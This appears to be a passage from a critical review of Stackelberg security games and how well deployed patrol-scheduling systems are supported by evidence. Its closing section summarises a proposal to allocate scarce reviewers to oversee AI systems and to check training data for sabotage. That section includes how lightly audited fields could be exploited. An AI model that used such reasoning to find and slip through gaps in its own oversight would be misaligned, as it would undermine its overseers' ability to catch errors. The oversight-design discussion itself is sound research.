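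An and colleagues tested the effect of such misjudgments in random games with payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker made five observations, a defender who assumed ten did 8 points worse than one who knew the number. A defender who assumed three did 13 points worse, and one who assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge did 36 points worse. Moderately overestimating how much the attacker watched was therefore safer than underestimating it. Planning for limited surveillance also did better than assuming perfect knowledge on the payoffs from Los Angeles airport's dog patrols.

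These attackers learned slowly, however. In the standard setting, each started with a belief equivalent to 55 days of evidence that the guards were equally likely to be anywhere, so ten real observations hardly changed it. The advantage shrank when attackers first expected an equilibrium schedule instead.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that a defender in a zero-sum game can usually plan for a fully informed attacker, even if the real one has made only a limited number of observations. An attacker who misjudges the odds can only do worse than one who knows them, and the defender gains whatever he loses, so the defender never loses more than planned. The defender may miss a chance to exploit the attacker's ignorance, but the most it can miss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number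 of observations.

The exact guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With payoffs between −1 and 1, two guards and 100 observations, the proof guarantees only that the defender's payoff falls short by at most 0.47. The guarantee that the defender never loses more than planned is more useful. It applies to PROTECT and TRUSTS, which used zero-sum payoffs, but not to the four-target example, where a confused attacker may choose the target that hurts the defender most.

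### When the attacker is indifferent

At the equilibrium of the four-target example, the defender loses from 0.50 to 4.67, depending on how the indifferent attacker breaks the tie. The standard fix, described in the first section, is to move a little coverage away from target 1 so that he strictly prefers to attack it.

A defender can steer an attacker by guarding one target slightly less only if the attacker can detect the difference. Blum and colleagues describe a game with two targets that the attacker values equally and one guard who splits his time evenly between them. The defender gains 1 if an attack on target 1 fails, loses 1 if an attack on target 2 succeeds, and gets 0 otherwise. An attacker who broke ties in the defender's favour would choose target 1, and the defender would average 0.5. But an attacker who watches for an odd number of days always sees one target guarded less often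 and attacks it. That target is equally likely to be either one, so the defender averages 0. If the guard covered target 1 on 49% of days, an attacker who knew the exact percentages would attack it. One who had to learn them by watching would need about 6,800 days, more than 18 years, to identify the less guarded target with 95% reliability. At 45%, he would need about nine months.

Sometimes no small change in coverage can break a tie between targets in the defender's favor, however well the attacker observes. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one team covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

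| Payoff | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 1 | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| Defender, if uncovered | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker, if covered | −1 | −2 | −3 | −8 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the team splits its time equally, targets 1, 2 and 3 are all worth 0 to the attacker. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that he picks target 2, which gives the defender 50. But the three targets always have the same coverage. If that coverage falls slightly, he prefers target 3, and if it rises slightly, he prefers target 1. No schedule makes target 2 strictly his best choice, so the defender can count on only about 0.

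Guo and colleagues propose the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which considers only attacks that some schedule can make strictly best for the attacker. Here the team covers the group of three 9/14 of the time and target 4 the other 5/14. Targets 1 and 4 are then equally attractive, but a tiny reduction in coverage at target 4 makes the attacker strictly prefer it, and the defender gets about 8.8. Finding this schedule requires solving one extra linear program per target to check whether the defender can induce an attack there.

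A nudge is always possible if any subset of a schedule is also a schedule and the attacked target has some coverage, because the defender can reduce coverage there without changing it elsewhere. In random games with a few long, fixed schedules, Guo and colleagues found that the equilibrium's predicted payoff was higher than the payoff it could guarantee in 18% to 38% of cases, depending on the setting. In 4% to 14% of cases, another schedule had a better guarantee.

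The payoffs in those games were whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes exact coincidences common. The example depends on one too. If both of the attacker's payoffs at target 2 were 0.01 higher, he would strictly prefer it at equal coverage and the defender would get its 50. If they were 0.01 lower, he would never choose it. Analysts create such coincidences when they rate targets in round numbers, and they cannot estimate an attacker's payoffs to within 0.01, so the defender has little reason to rely on getting 50.

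Bulinski and colleagues show that, even without coincidences in the payoffs, the best commitment is almost always unique, and if it randomizes, it almost always depends on a tie between the follower's responses. As long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff changes linearly with the odds, so the best commitment lies at a corner of one of the regions described in the previous section. At a corner that involves randomizing, two responses are equally good for the follower, but they are equally good for the leader only by coincidence. The difference for the leader is also rarely tiny. If the payoffs range from −W to W, the chance that the difference is smaller than a given amount shrinks in proportion to that amount divided by W.

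This is consistent with the older result that a nearby schedule nearly always gives the leader almost the same payoff. But that nearby schedule is still close to a point where a small mistake by the follower greatly reduces the leader's payoff. Bulinski and colleagues therefore recommend schedules that allow for near-ties, such as those that plan for an attacker who may attack any target whose payoff is within a margin of the best.

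### A glimpse of today's schedule

An attacker who knows the odds and sees part of today's schedule can work out much of the rest. In the four-target example, the defender rolls a die each morning to choose a pair of targets. Suppose the attacker walks past target 1 before deciding.

- If he sees dogs, the roll was 1, 2 or 3. Dogs are at target 4 on only one of those rolls, so he attacks it, and the defender expects to lose 7.33.
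- If he sees none, the roll was 4, 5 or 6. Dogs are certainly at target 4, but they are at target 3 on only one roll in three. He attacks target 3, and the defender expects to lose 2.

The average loss is 4.67, even though every target has exactly the coverage the equilibrium requires. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows that a coverage vector no longer describes a schedule well enough, because the defender also has to know how often each pair of targets is guarded at the same time. The paper proves that finding the best schedule is then NP-hard, even if guards can go anywhere and only one target leaks.

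With four targets, we can still work out the defender's best plan by hand. If the defender knows that the attacker will check target 1, its best plan is to leave that target open every day. The attacker then attacks target 1, and the defender loses 1. In the example that Xu and colleagues use, the best plan is instead to guard the watched target every day. In both cases the watched target's status never changes, so the attacker learns nothing about the other targets by checking it.

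The defender seldom knows which target he will check. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, propose keeping the coverage and choosing the most random lottery that delivers it. Their measure of randomness is Shannon entropy,

−(the sum of p(S) · log p(S) over all allocations S),

where p(S) is the probability of allocation S. In the four-target example, the resulting lottery uses all six pairs instead of four.

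| Pair of targets with dogs | Die lottery | Maximum-entropy lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 9% |
| 1 and 3 | 33% | 15% |
| 1 and 4 | 17% | 26% |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 9% |
| 2 and 4 | 33% | 15% |
| 3 and 4 | 17% | 26% |
| Loss if he checks target 1 | 4.67 | 3.44 |

The loss is lower but still large. With two dog teams and four targets, a team at one target always leaves fewer for the others, and Xu and colleagues prove that no lottery can remove this correlation completely. The correlation matters less when there are many targets and patrols move around.

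The standard algorithms make it easier for an attacker who sees part of a schedule to infer the rest, because they use as few schedules as possible. This was an advantage for the air marshals, since a lottery over 201 joint schedules could produce any achievable coverage of 200 flights. In one of the paper's examples, two rangers patrol four areas of a park using a lottery over three plans. A poacher who checks one area in the morning can always identify an area that will have no ranger that afternoon. In simulated games with 100 flights, the solver designed for the marshals used 53 joint schedules on average, while the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different ones in 100,000 draws.

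In such a lottery, each target has a weight, and the probability of an allocation is proportional to the product of its targets' weights. In the four-target example the weights are 1, 0.59, 1 and 1.69. An algorithm can draw allocations with the right probabilities, without listing them all, if it can compute the sum of these products over all allocations. For patrols that move through space and time, this sum is intractable in general, but Xu and colleagues found fast methods for small numbers of patrollers and for marshals on round trips. For other cases, they offer a simpler method that repeatedly picks a random direction and adds the schedule that lies farthest in that direction.

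They tested the methods on simulated zero-sum games. With two patrollers, nine areas and nine time steps, an attacker who saw six of the areas at the start did hardly better against the maximum-entropy lottery than one who saw nothing, because the patrollers' last positions were hard to predict from their first. A schedule designed for a particular leak beat the lottery only when the defender knew exactly which target leaked. It did worse when the defender guessed wrong or when the attacker had spread a false rumour about a leak, a trick related to deceiving a defender who learns. In January 2018 the method was being tested for the air marshals' software.

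An attacker may also watch a patrol continuously. In *Adversarial patrolling games*, Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012) study an attacker who sees where the patroller is now and reasons about its next moves.

### Warnings that may be bluffs

The defender can also reveal information on purpose. In 2015 Haifeng Xu, Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues proposed doing this by issuing warnings, some of them false.

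Suppose the defender has dogs at target 4 on only half the days. An attack then gives the attacker 2.5 and the defender −6 on average, so he attacks. Now suppose a camera detects him as he approaches, and a loudspeaker can announce that a dog team is on site. If he turns back, both sides get 0. The defender plays the announcement whenever dogs are there and on half of the days when they are not.

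| | Share of days | Best choice | Attacker's payoff | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, dogs present | 50% | Turn back | 0 | 0 |
| Warning, no dogs | 25% | Turn back | 0 | 0 |
| No warning, no dogs | 25% | Attack | 10 | 10 |

One warning in three is a bluff. An attacker who ignores a warning expects 2/3 · (−5) + 1/3 · 10 = 0, the same as if he turns back, and slightly fewer bluffs would make turning back better. The defender's average loss falls from 6 to 2.5 without any extra dogs.

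The attacker still gets 2.5 on average. The defender gains because the attacker no longer attacks on days when dogs are there, and those attacks hurt both sides. In a zero-sum game no outcome hurts both sides, and Xu, Dughmi and colleagues note that giving the attacker information then always hurts the defender.

The scheme fails if the defender bluffs too often. If the defender gave false warnings on 30% of all days instead of 25%, the attacker would do better to ignore them and always attack, and the loss would return to 6. People may not respond to warnings so precisely. In an online game that simulated insider attacks, Cranford and colleagues reported in 2020 that players attacked far more often than a perfectly rational attacker would. In the example, an attacker who ignores the warnings leaves the defender no worse off than if there were no warnings, as long as the defender hasn't moved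 dogs elsewhere, expecting bluffs to replace them.

The detector can also fail. In 2020 Bondi and colleagues simulated conservation drones that can signal to poachers, and found that a defender who ignores detection errors may do worse than one without drones. A scheme that allows for errors can still work, because the poacher doesn't know whether the drone has seen him.

### Secrecy or a public commitment

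Agencies generally keep their schedules secret, yet the defender's advantage in the Stackelberg model comes from the attacker knowing how likely each target is to be covered. In the four-target example, the defender loses 0.50 if the attacker knows these probabilities, and 1.32 if he doesn't know them but reasons his way to the Nash equilibrium. If he instead assumes that every target has dogs half the time, he attacks target 4 and the defender loses 4.67.

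An agency could publish the odds that each target will be guarded and still keep each day's schedule secret. Publishing helps only when the two sides value targets differently and the attacker believes the figures. In a zero-sum game, an attacker who knows less can only do worse, so a port that models its patrols this way has no reason to publish its odds. Visible patrols are more convincing than an announcement, but the attacker takes a long time to learn the odds from them.

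A defender can also disguise only some of its resources. In 2017 Guo, An and Kiekintveld compared this strategy with a public commitment and found that either can be better, depending on the payoffs. Disguise suits a defender whose attacker would otherwise count the visible guards and go where there are none. Air marshals already work undercover, so an attacker cannot easily learn by watching how likely a flight is to have one, and the service cannot easily use those odds to influence his choice of flight. The disguise may be imperfect. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues cite a 2006 ABC News report that terrorists could spot undercover marshals. An attacker who spots one at the gate knows that flight is protected, and if the service uses only a few dozen joint schedules, he may also be able to work out whether many other flights are.

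## How much evidence there is that the systems work

Systems like ARMOR are hard to evaluate, partly because schedules kept secret from attackers are usually kept secret from evaluators too. Taylor and colleagues, who proposed a framework for evaluating such systems in 2010, list secrecy as one of several obstacles to proof. Another is that attacks are rare. Suppose an airport suffers a serious attack once in 20 years on average, and the software would halve that rate. A trial would need about 1,000 years of airport operation with the software and 1,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Taylor and colleagues consider switching a system on and off to compare results impractical and possibly unethical. And when the software deters someone, nobody finds out, because no attack takes place.

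Banks can test card-fraud detection more easily than police can test patrol schedules. Banks learn afterwards which payments were fraudulent, see many cases, and can run several detection methods on the same payments, whereas a police force can send its dogs out on only one schedule at a time.

### Six kinds of test

Taylor and colleagues sort the possible tests into six kinds and rate examples of each for accuracy and cost.

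| Kind of test | Accuracy | Cost | What it can establish | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical: calculate the best attack on each schedule | High | Low | Which schedule is better if the model is right | Whether the payoffs and the attacker are realistic |
| Simulated: run attacks in a computer model of the site | High | Low | How a schedule copes with a more detailed setting | The effect of anything the programmers left out |
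| Laboratory: volunteers play the attacker | Medium | Medium | Whether people choose as the model predicts | Whether terrorists choose as volunteers do |
| Natural: count arrests and foiled attacks | Low | Low | That the system catches somebody | How many attackers got through or stayed away |
| Field: mock attackers probe the real defences | Low | High | Whether the guards and equipment work in practice | How often real attacks would succeed |
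| Expert opinion | Low | Medium | Whether the defences have an obvious flaw | How much safer they make anyone |

"Accuracy" here mostly means how exact and repeatable a result is. A calculation about an imaginary attacker scores high, while an exercise with real guards scores low because nobody can repeat it often. An agency that chose its tests by the accuracy column would learn a lot about the model but little about its own airport. Security specialists tend to give exactness and repeatability less weight. In a multi-year US aviation project that compared seven ways of assessing airport security, the top-ranked method averaged expert opinions.

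Taylor and colleagues suggest measuring deterrence indirectly, for example by comparing arrests at the checkpoints with arrests elsewhere at the airport. If checkpoint arrests rose while the others stayed level, the checkpoints had probably improved. A fall in both could mean that offenders were staying away. The researchers could not try this because the police treated the figures as sensitive.

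Another suggestion is to let the attacker in the model stay at home or choose a different site. Taylor and colleagues count an attacker who goes elsewhere as a success for ARMOR, because its job is to protect one airport. That standard is reasonable for the airport police, but the Department of Homeland Security, which funded the research, also has to consider the other sites.

### What each system has to show

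The table lists the strongest evidence for each system from the earlier sections. "Predicted harm" means the defender's payoff in the model.

| System | Strongest evidence | Compared with | Who evaluated it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR (airport police) | Calculations and simulations, with support from laboratory games | An even lottery and imitations of the old rota | Developers | Predicted harm |
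| IRIS (air marshals) | In-house evaluation with secret details | Human schedulers | The air marshal service | Unpublished |
| PROTECT (Coast Guard) | Patrol records before and after | The station's earlier patrols | Developers and the Coast Guard | Predictability, plus the opinion of mock attackers |
| TRUSTS (Metro) | Field trial on 21 days | Equal-probability schedules that officers often changed | Developers | Captures |
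| GUARDS and screening games (TSA) | Simulations | Uniform checks, or checks by risk level alone | Developers | Predicted harm |
| PAWS (wildlife parks) | Field tests in which rangers did not know the ratings | Areas that the model rated less risky | Developers, with rangers | Captures, mostly of snares |

There is no evidence that any of the systems reduced actual harm. The developers took part in every evaluation except the air marshals' own. Only the TRUSTS trial ran two kinds of schedule in the same place during the same weeks. The PAWS tests did not compare PAWS patrols with the patrols rangers would otherwise have made.

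Some summaries make the evidence sound stronger. In his lecture slides *Game Theory and Security* (2022), Tambe reports that IRIS outperformed expert human schedulers over six months. He cites *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2009), testimony to Congress by Lord, a GAO director. Without details of the comparison, outsiders cannot tell how the service scored the two sets of schedules.

According to the same slides, PROTECT increased the defender's expected payoff in Boston by 350%. Like the percentages for IRIS, this figure depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. In the four-target example, the defender's payoff rises from −6 under an even lottery to −0.5 under the equilibrium schedule. Adding 10 to all the defender's payoffs doesn't change how the schedules compare, but the payoff now rises from 4 to 9.5, or about 140%. If we add 7 instead, it rises from 1 to 6.5, or 550%.

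### What the systems are worth in dollars

Since 2016, researchers at CREATE, the USC centre that supported ARMOR and PROTECT, have estimated the value of research that the Department of Homeland Security funded. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) covers ten products for the Coast Guard. It puts the median estimate of their combined net value at about $385 million, with a 5% chance that the value is below $54 million and a 5% chance that it is above $877 million.

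Most of that total has nothing to do with game theory. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, attributes two thirds of it, $256 million, to a model that forecasts coastal flooding, $35.5 million (9%) to PROTECT and $29 million to ARMOR. The ten products are also not a typical sample. Coast Guard staff rated 200 products by likely use and impact, and Maya warns that the selection does not represent all the projects. The same caution applies to *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022), which summarises 25 such analyses and reports that benefits exceeded costs in every one.

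CREATE classes PROTECT's $35.5 million benefit as reduced vulnerability at the same cost, so it is not money the Coast Guard saved. Such an estimate depends on the chance of an attack, the damage it would do, and how much the patrols lower its chance of success. The benefit averages about $3.6 million a year over ten years. PROTECT would produce that benefit if the yearly chance of a successful attack doing $7.2 billion of damage were 1 in 1,000 and PROTECT halved that chance. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be $0.36 million a year, and nobody has the data to tell which chance is closer to the truth.

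The ten-year benefit estimate covers six past years and four future ones. Tambe's slides date PROTECT "2011-2017". If the Coast Guard stopped using it in 2017, up to two fifths of the estimated benefit never occurred.

Almost all of ARMOR's estimated value comes from savings on staff. Maya assumes that the airport police needed four teams before ARMOR and two afterwards, which saves about $3 million a year. Extra seizures of drugs and guns add $145,000. From 2008 to 2017, the estimated benefits total $31.8 million and the costs $1.1 million.

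The slides give no source for the halving. It resembles the result that three well-scheduled dog teams could outperform six, but that result comes from the model and doesn't show that the police employed fewer teams. The police were also running more checkpoints than before. Maya's sensitivity chart varies the overtime, the years of use and the value of each seizure, but not the number of teams saved. The net benefit would be about $15.6 million if ARMOR saved one team instead of two, and about $0.4 million if it saved none.

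The largest estimate, $530 million, is for IRIS, which schedules air marshals. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) covers ARMOR and IRIS and concludes that, "given the rationality assumption", analysts can value a relative increase in security without knowing how secure the flights are. The assumption is presumably that the agency already spends sensibly, so its last dollar buys about a dollar's worth of safety.

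On that reasoning, a small improvement to an expensive programme is worth a great deal. Congress gave the air marshals $735 million in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. If a service with that budget became 7% more effective for ten years, the gain would be worth about $515 million. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the marshals are worth their budget. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general doubted their value in *FAMS’ Contribution to Aviation Transportation Security is Questionable* (2017), and GAO found in the same year that TSA had no data on their effectiveness.

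*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tambe's group at Harvard, states that security games have saved the US government over $100 million, citing the two benefit-cost studies above. In CREATE's figures, PROTECT and ARMOR together come to $64.5 million, so the total passes $100 million only with IRIS, which raises it to about $594 million.

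CREATE, a research centre, values the three systems at several hundred million dollars. It classes only ARMOR's $29 million as a cost saving, and the Los Angeles airport police would have saved that money, not the federal government. The rest is an estimate of what extra security is worth, based on gains that nobody has measured directly. Most of the total is therefore not money saved, although Tambe's 2022 slides listed PROTECT's $35 million under the heading "Savings".

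*Customer Satisfaction Feedback on R&D Projects* (Byrd, Maya and colleagues, 2025) gives another figure for PROTECT, a 50% improvement in operations. Two people answered the five-to-ten-minute questionnaire being tried out in the study. One worked in research and development, and the other was the former director of the centre that had funded PROTECT.

### Habit, simple lotteries and game theory

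Claims that these systems work often merge two questions: whether planned randomness beats human habit, and whether game-theoretic weights beat simpler ones.

There is good evidence that people leave patterns when they schedule patrols. The U.S. Coast Guard says its own patrols had them, and Boston's records showed less patrolling on one day each week. According to GAO, a federally funded research institute recommended in 2006 that the air marshals choose flights less predictably. Software can leave patterns too. Defense Media Network reports that analysts at another university centre found patterns both in the Coast Guard's old records and in early versions of PROTECT, which the developers then corrected.

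An agency could test how much habit makes its patrols predictable without putting anyone at risk or needing any attacks. It could give analysts 60 days of old patrol records and 60 days of software schedules, without saying which was which, and pay them for naming a time and place with no guards on day 61. If they did better against the old patrols, habit was making gaps easier to find. The test would not measure harm.

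There is much less evidence about the weights. Taylor and colleagues find strong support for ARMOR over hand-made and uniformly random schedules, but expect comparisons with better alternatives to be less clear-cut. An obvious alternative is to divide coverage in proportion to what the defender would lose at each target if it were unguarded. In the four-target example, those losses are 1, 2, 3 and 10. Target 4's share of two dog teams would be more than one team, so it gets a permanent team, and the other three targets share the second team in the ratio 1:2:3.

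| Schedule | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to a noisy attacker (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 6.00 | 5.20 |
| Weighted by the defender's losses | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Equilibrium | 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
| BRQR | 0.07, 0.46, 0.60, 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.08 |

The weighted lottery achieves most of the equilibrium schedule's gain over an even lottery and needs no information about the attacker. It does better than the equilibrium schedule if the attacker is noisy. Game theory can help more with other payoffs or fewer guards. With one dog team instead of two, the weighted lottery loses 2.44 to a perfect attacker, and the equilibrium schedule loses 1.90. But a trial that compares game theory only with habit or an even lottery cannot show that the game theory mattered.

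The Metro would be a good place to test game-theoretic schedules, because fare evasion is common and staff can count it. Each line could rotate in random order through the old practice, a lottery weighted by passenger numbers, and the game-theoretic schedule, with the same number of officers each time. Each would run for several months so that riders could learn the odds of being checked. Separate staff who issue no fines would check tickets on randomly chosen trains, so the count would include evaders whom patrols missed and would fall if patrols deterred evasion. Detecting a drop in evasion from 6% to 5% would take about 8,100 riders under each schedule, and several times more if riders on the same train tend to behave alike.

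For terrorism, the closest substitute is a blind test with mock attackers. Each team would watch one kind of schedule for the same length of time, without knowing which kind, and then choose a target. Evaluators would compare the expected damage. Boston's mock attackers, who had also advised the crews, could not provide this comparison. Before paying for such a test, an agency could use its own payoffs to calculate how much the schedules differ. If the gap is as small as the 0.33 between the weighted lottery and the equilibrium in the table, a few mock attacks would not detect it.

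## What it takes for an agency to adopt such a system

An agency that wants to use a security game first has to assign numerical payoffs to its targets. The four-target example needs 16 payoffs, four for each target. The largest dog-patrol game at Los Angeles airport covered seven terminals and four attacker types, so it needed 112 payoffs for one time slot. These payoffs changed with the number of passengers.

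### Turning judgement into payoffs

Most of the systems reduced the work of setting payoffs by using formulas to calculate them from facts about each target. PROTECT's zero-sum assumption meant that one set of values could serve for both the attacker and the defender.

Doubling all the attacker's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which target he prefers. In the four-target example, an analyst can therefore fix two of the attacker's eight payoffs, say 10 for attacking terminal 4 without dogs and −5 for attacking it with dogs. The analyst can get the other six by asking an officer to compare targets, for example how often dogs would have to be at terminal 4 before the attacker would be equally willing to attack terminal 3 with no dogs there. If the officer says 40% of the time, attacking terminal 3 without dogs is worth 10 − 0.4 · 15 = 4 to the attacker.

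An officer can probably picture dogs at a terminal two days in five more easily than a value of 4 points. But the answers are still guesses about an unknown attacker, and small errors matter. If the officer says 50%, terminal 3 is valued at 2.5, and a schedule based on that figure loses 1.79 instead of 0.50. The shortcut also assumes that the attacker always picks his best target, because under quantal response the size of the payoffs affects how accurately he chooses.

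An and colleagues explained the model's assumptions to the Coast Guard early on, along with what data it needed and how the data would affect the schedules. Working through these questions also made the Coast Guard ask why crews carried out each activity and whether it was enough. As an unplanned benefit, it wrote new tactics and procedures.

### Choosing what to schedule

The Coast Guard complained that PROTECT's first routes micromanaged its crews, so the researchers grouped targets into patrol areas. This also reduced the number of travel times planners needed. For example, 25 targets make 300 pairs, while nine areas make only 36.

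An and colleagues conclude that researchers have to work with several levels of an agency at once. Boat crews prompted the change to patrol areas, while headquarters and the team of mock attackers prompted the researchers to model the attacker with quantal response instead of assuming perfect rationality.

Scheduling patrols by larger areas leaves some of the randomising to crews. Suppose a patrol area contains two piers, and a crew always inspects the one nearer the base. The software counts both as protected, but an attacker who watches the farther pier will never see a boat stop there. The agency could look for such habits in its boats' position records.

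### Explaining randomness

One PROTECT user complained that the schedule couldn't be random because the same patrol area kept coming up. The software was right to repeat that area, which was worth about ten times as much as the areas that boats rarely visited. In the four-target example, dogs are at target 4 on all five days of a working week about 13% of the time, and in another 13% of weeks target 2 gets no dogs. Anyone who expects a random schedule to rotate evenly among targets will think both are faults.

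Another user noticed that 60 days of test schedules contained no patrol starting at 4 am or 4 pm. The software chose each start time at random, with all 24 hours equally likely. Each hour has a 7.8% chance, or (23/24)^60, of never being chosen, so about 1.9 hours go unused on average. Only one 60-day schedule in nine would use every hour.

The chance of missing both of those particular hours is about 1 in 185, and the chance of missing some clock time both morning and evening is about 6%. That 6% is low enough to justify the user's question but much too high to prove a fault. Generating a few thousand days of schedules would show whether there is one, because every hour should come up about equally often if the software is working.

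The researchers responded with a briefing on probability for non-specialists. If they had instead changed the software to match what the user expected, for example by using every hour of the day once before repeating any, an attacker who had recorded 23 patrols would have known the hour of the next one.

### Overrides, and life after the research project

PROTECT lets a planner accept a schedule or add constraints and run the software again. Running it again can increase the defender's loss, even though the software produced every schedule on offer. Suppose an officer in the four-target example rerolls the die whenever it leaves terminal 4 without dogs. Terminal 4 then always has dogs, and coverage of the other three becomes 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Terminal 3 is now worth 2 to the attacker, and the defender's loss rises from 0.50 to 2.25. An agency can catch this by calculating coverage from the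 patrols its officers carried out.

The agency also has to maintain the software after the researchers leave. PROTECT ran on computers with no network connection and relied on CPLEX, a commercial solver, so the agency needed a licence and someone to install updates by hand. The data behind the payoffs also need updating, as they did at Los Angeles airport after five years.

Staff turnover makes this harder. The 2013 paper on Boston's patrols has five Coast Guard co-authors, with addresses in New London, Portsmouth, Los Angeles and Seattle. Whether or not they had ever been stationed in Boston, the people who knew the model best were not at the station that used it. A new planner there could follow the schedules without being able to explain them.

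Research grants like the one that funded PROTECT are better suited to developing new algorithms and running trials than to years of routine maintenance, which a company could take over. *Stackelberg Security Games* credits many applications to research at USC "(and spin-offs)" but does not name the spin-offs or the agencies they served, so it is unclear whether a company ever maintained any of these systems.

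### Traffic police in Israel

The same survey lists traffic monitoring in Israel as an application of security games, but the researchers who built that system disagree. In *When Security Games Hit Traffic*, Rosenfeld, Maksimov and Kraus (2020) call Stackelberg games unsuitable for preventing road accidents, because drivers react to the police cars they see or hear about and do not work out the probability of meeting one. Their software gives the police a fixed plan for the day instead of a randomized one.

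The plan minimises the expected number of serious accidents, which is

the sum of risk(e, t) · (1 − eff(e, t)) over all road segments e and hours t.

Here risk(e, t) measures how likely a serious accident is without police, and eff(e, t) is the share of that risk that patrols remove. The researchers estimated the risk from 11 years of accident records, so officers did not have to value each road. They took the effect of a patrol, 36%, from a study of police cars in Dallas. They had no data on how long the effect lasts, so they relied on police estimates. The effect halves with each hour after the patrol, and a patrol on a neighbouring road has an effect of 5%. When several effects overlap, the largest counts in full and the others count half, so a car that stays for a second hour removes 36% + 9% = 45% of the risk.

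Getting the system onto the roads took a year and a half. The researchers needed security clearance to see confidential data, which took about six months. The police asked for meal breaks in the schedule and for the option of driving along a road without enforcing the law there. They also kept the software off their own network.

From January to April 2019, the Shfela district, which has about 100 road segments, received a new 24-hour schedule every morning. Officers adjusted it during the day when they had to, but the researchers did not get a record of the changes. Serious accidents fell by 16%, from 77 in the same months of 2018 to 65, compared with falls of 9.5% in a similar neighbouring district and 11% in the rest of the country.

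If Shfela had followed the national trend, it would have had 68 or 69 accidents, so the system may have prevented three or four. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they could not expect a statistically significant result from so short a trial.

Most of the improvement came in the first two months. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that drivers may have learned a repeating plan, although the change could also be noise. If drivers did learn it, they were behaving more like the attacker in a Stackelberg game than the model assumed. One proposed remedy is to give every road a small random chance of a patrol. In 2020 the police were using the system and considering it for more districts.

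### Border patrols in Chile

Border precincts in Chile have to pool their officers to carry out preventive patrols. *Building real stackelberg security games for border patrols* (Bucarey, 2017) models this as a security game in which neighbouring precincts pair up and patrol a location in one of the two precincts. The defender has to randomize over the pairs as well as the locations.

Bucarey, Casorrán and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating resources in Stackelberg Security Games*, avoid listing every possible way to pair up precincts by using the probability of each pair. This runs into the same problem as the air marshals' ring of flights. Suppose precincts A, B and C all border one another. If each of the three possible pairs had a probability of 1/2, every precinct would seem fully used. But only one pair can form at a time, leaving one precinct out, so the three probabilities can add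 up to no more than 1. Every group with an odd number of precincts needs a similar limit, and the number of such groups grows exponentially with the number of precincts.

Bucarey used past crime data to estimate the risk in each patrol area and tested the method on a simplified case inspired by the real border. According to the 2018 survey, Chile and Argentina were testing security games against drug smuggling. No public record appears to show that either country used them routinely.

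### Agencies that do not plan together

Chile's precincts answer to one planner, but at a US airport the local police and TSA may guard the same terminal under separate plans. Jiarui Gan, Edith Elkind and Michael Wooldridge studied games with several uncoordinated defenders in 2018, and the four-target example shows how much worse the outcome can be without coordination.

Suppose the two dog teams belong to two agencies. Each knows the best total coverage and tries to supply half of it, so it sends its team to targets 1 to 4 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/3. Because the agencies choose targets at random, independently of each other, both teams go to the same target on 26% of days, and on those days the second team adds nothing.

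| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with one joint draw | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Coverage with separate draws | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Attacker's payoff with separate draws | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.67 |

The attacker goes to target 4, and the defenders together lose 5.56 instead of 0.50. They would lose 6 under the even lottery, so this is almost as bad.

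The agencies could solve the problem with a single agreement to divide the targets. One would take targets 1 and 3 and toss a coin each morning to choose between them. The other would take targets 2 and 4 and send its dogs to target 4 two days in three. Every target would then have the right coverage without the agencies sharing a daily schedule.

This works less well if each agency cares only about its own targets. The attacker is indifferent among all four targets, so the first agency could steer him to target 1 by guarding it slightly less. It would then lose about 0.50, but it loses nothing if he attacks one of the other agency's targets. If it refuses, he may choose target 4, where the second agency loses 4.67. The second agency can't prevent this alone, because it already needs its whole team to hold its two targets at 0. The evaluation of ARMOR was similarly narrow, because it counted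 an attacker who went elsewhere as a success.

### Reviewers of AI systems

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to oversee AI systems, because qualified reviewers are scarce there too. The targets would be fields where people use a model, such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources would be human experts and weaker AI models that test it. Payoffs would differ between fields, since errors in coding may be common but minor, while errors in medicine may be rare but very harmful. The attacker could be a person who exploits lightly checked fields, or could represent uncertainty about where the model will fail. The proposal also covers checking training data for sabotage and deciding which model should do which task. It includes no experiments, and Kim and colleagues list estimating payoffs among its main challenges. To value an attack on training data, auditors would need to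 know how much the corrupted data changes the model's behaviour, despite noisy data and possible collusion among annotators. Once a model is in use, the range of tasks is open-ended and the payoffs may shift quickly. Kim and colleagues also regard an attacker who knows the audit policy as a cautious assumption, but that is guaranteed only if the game is zero-sum.
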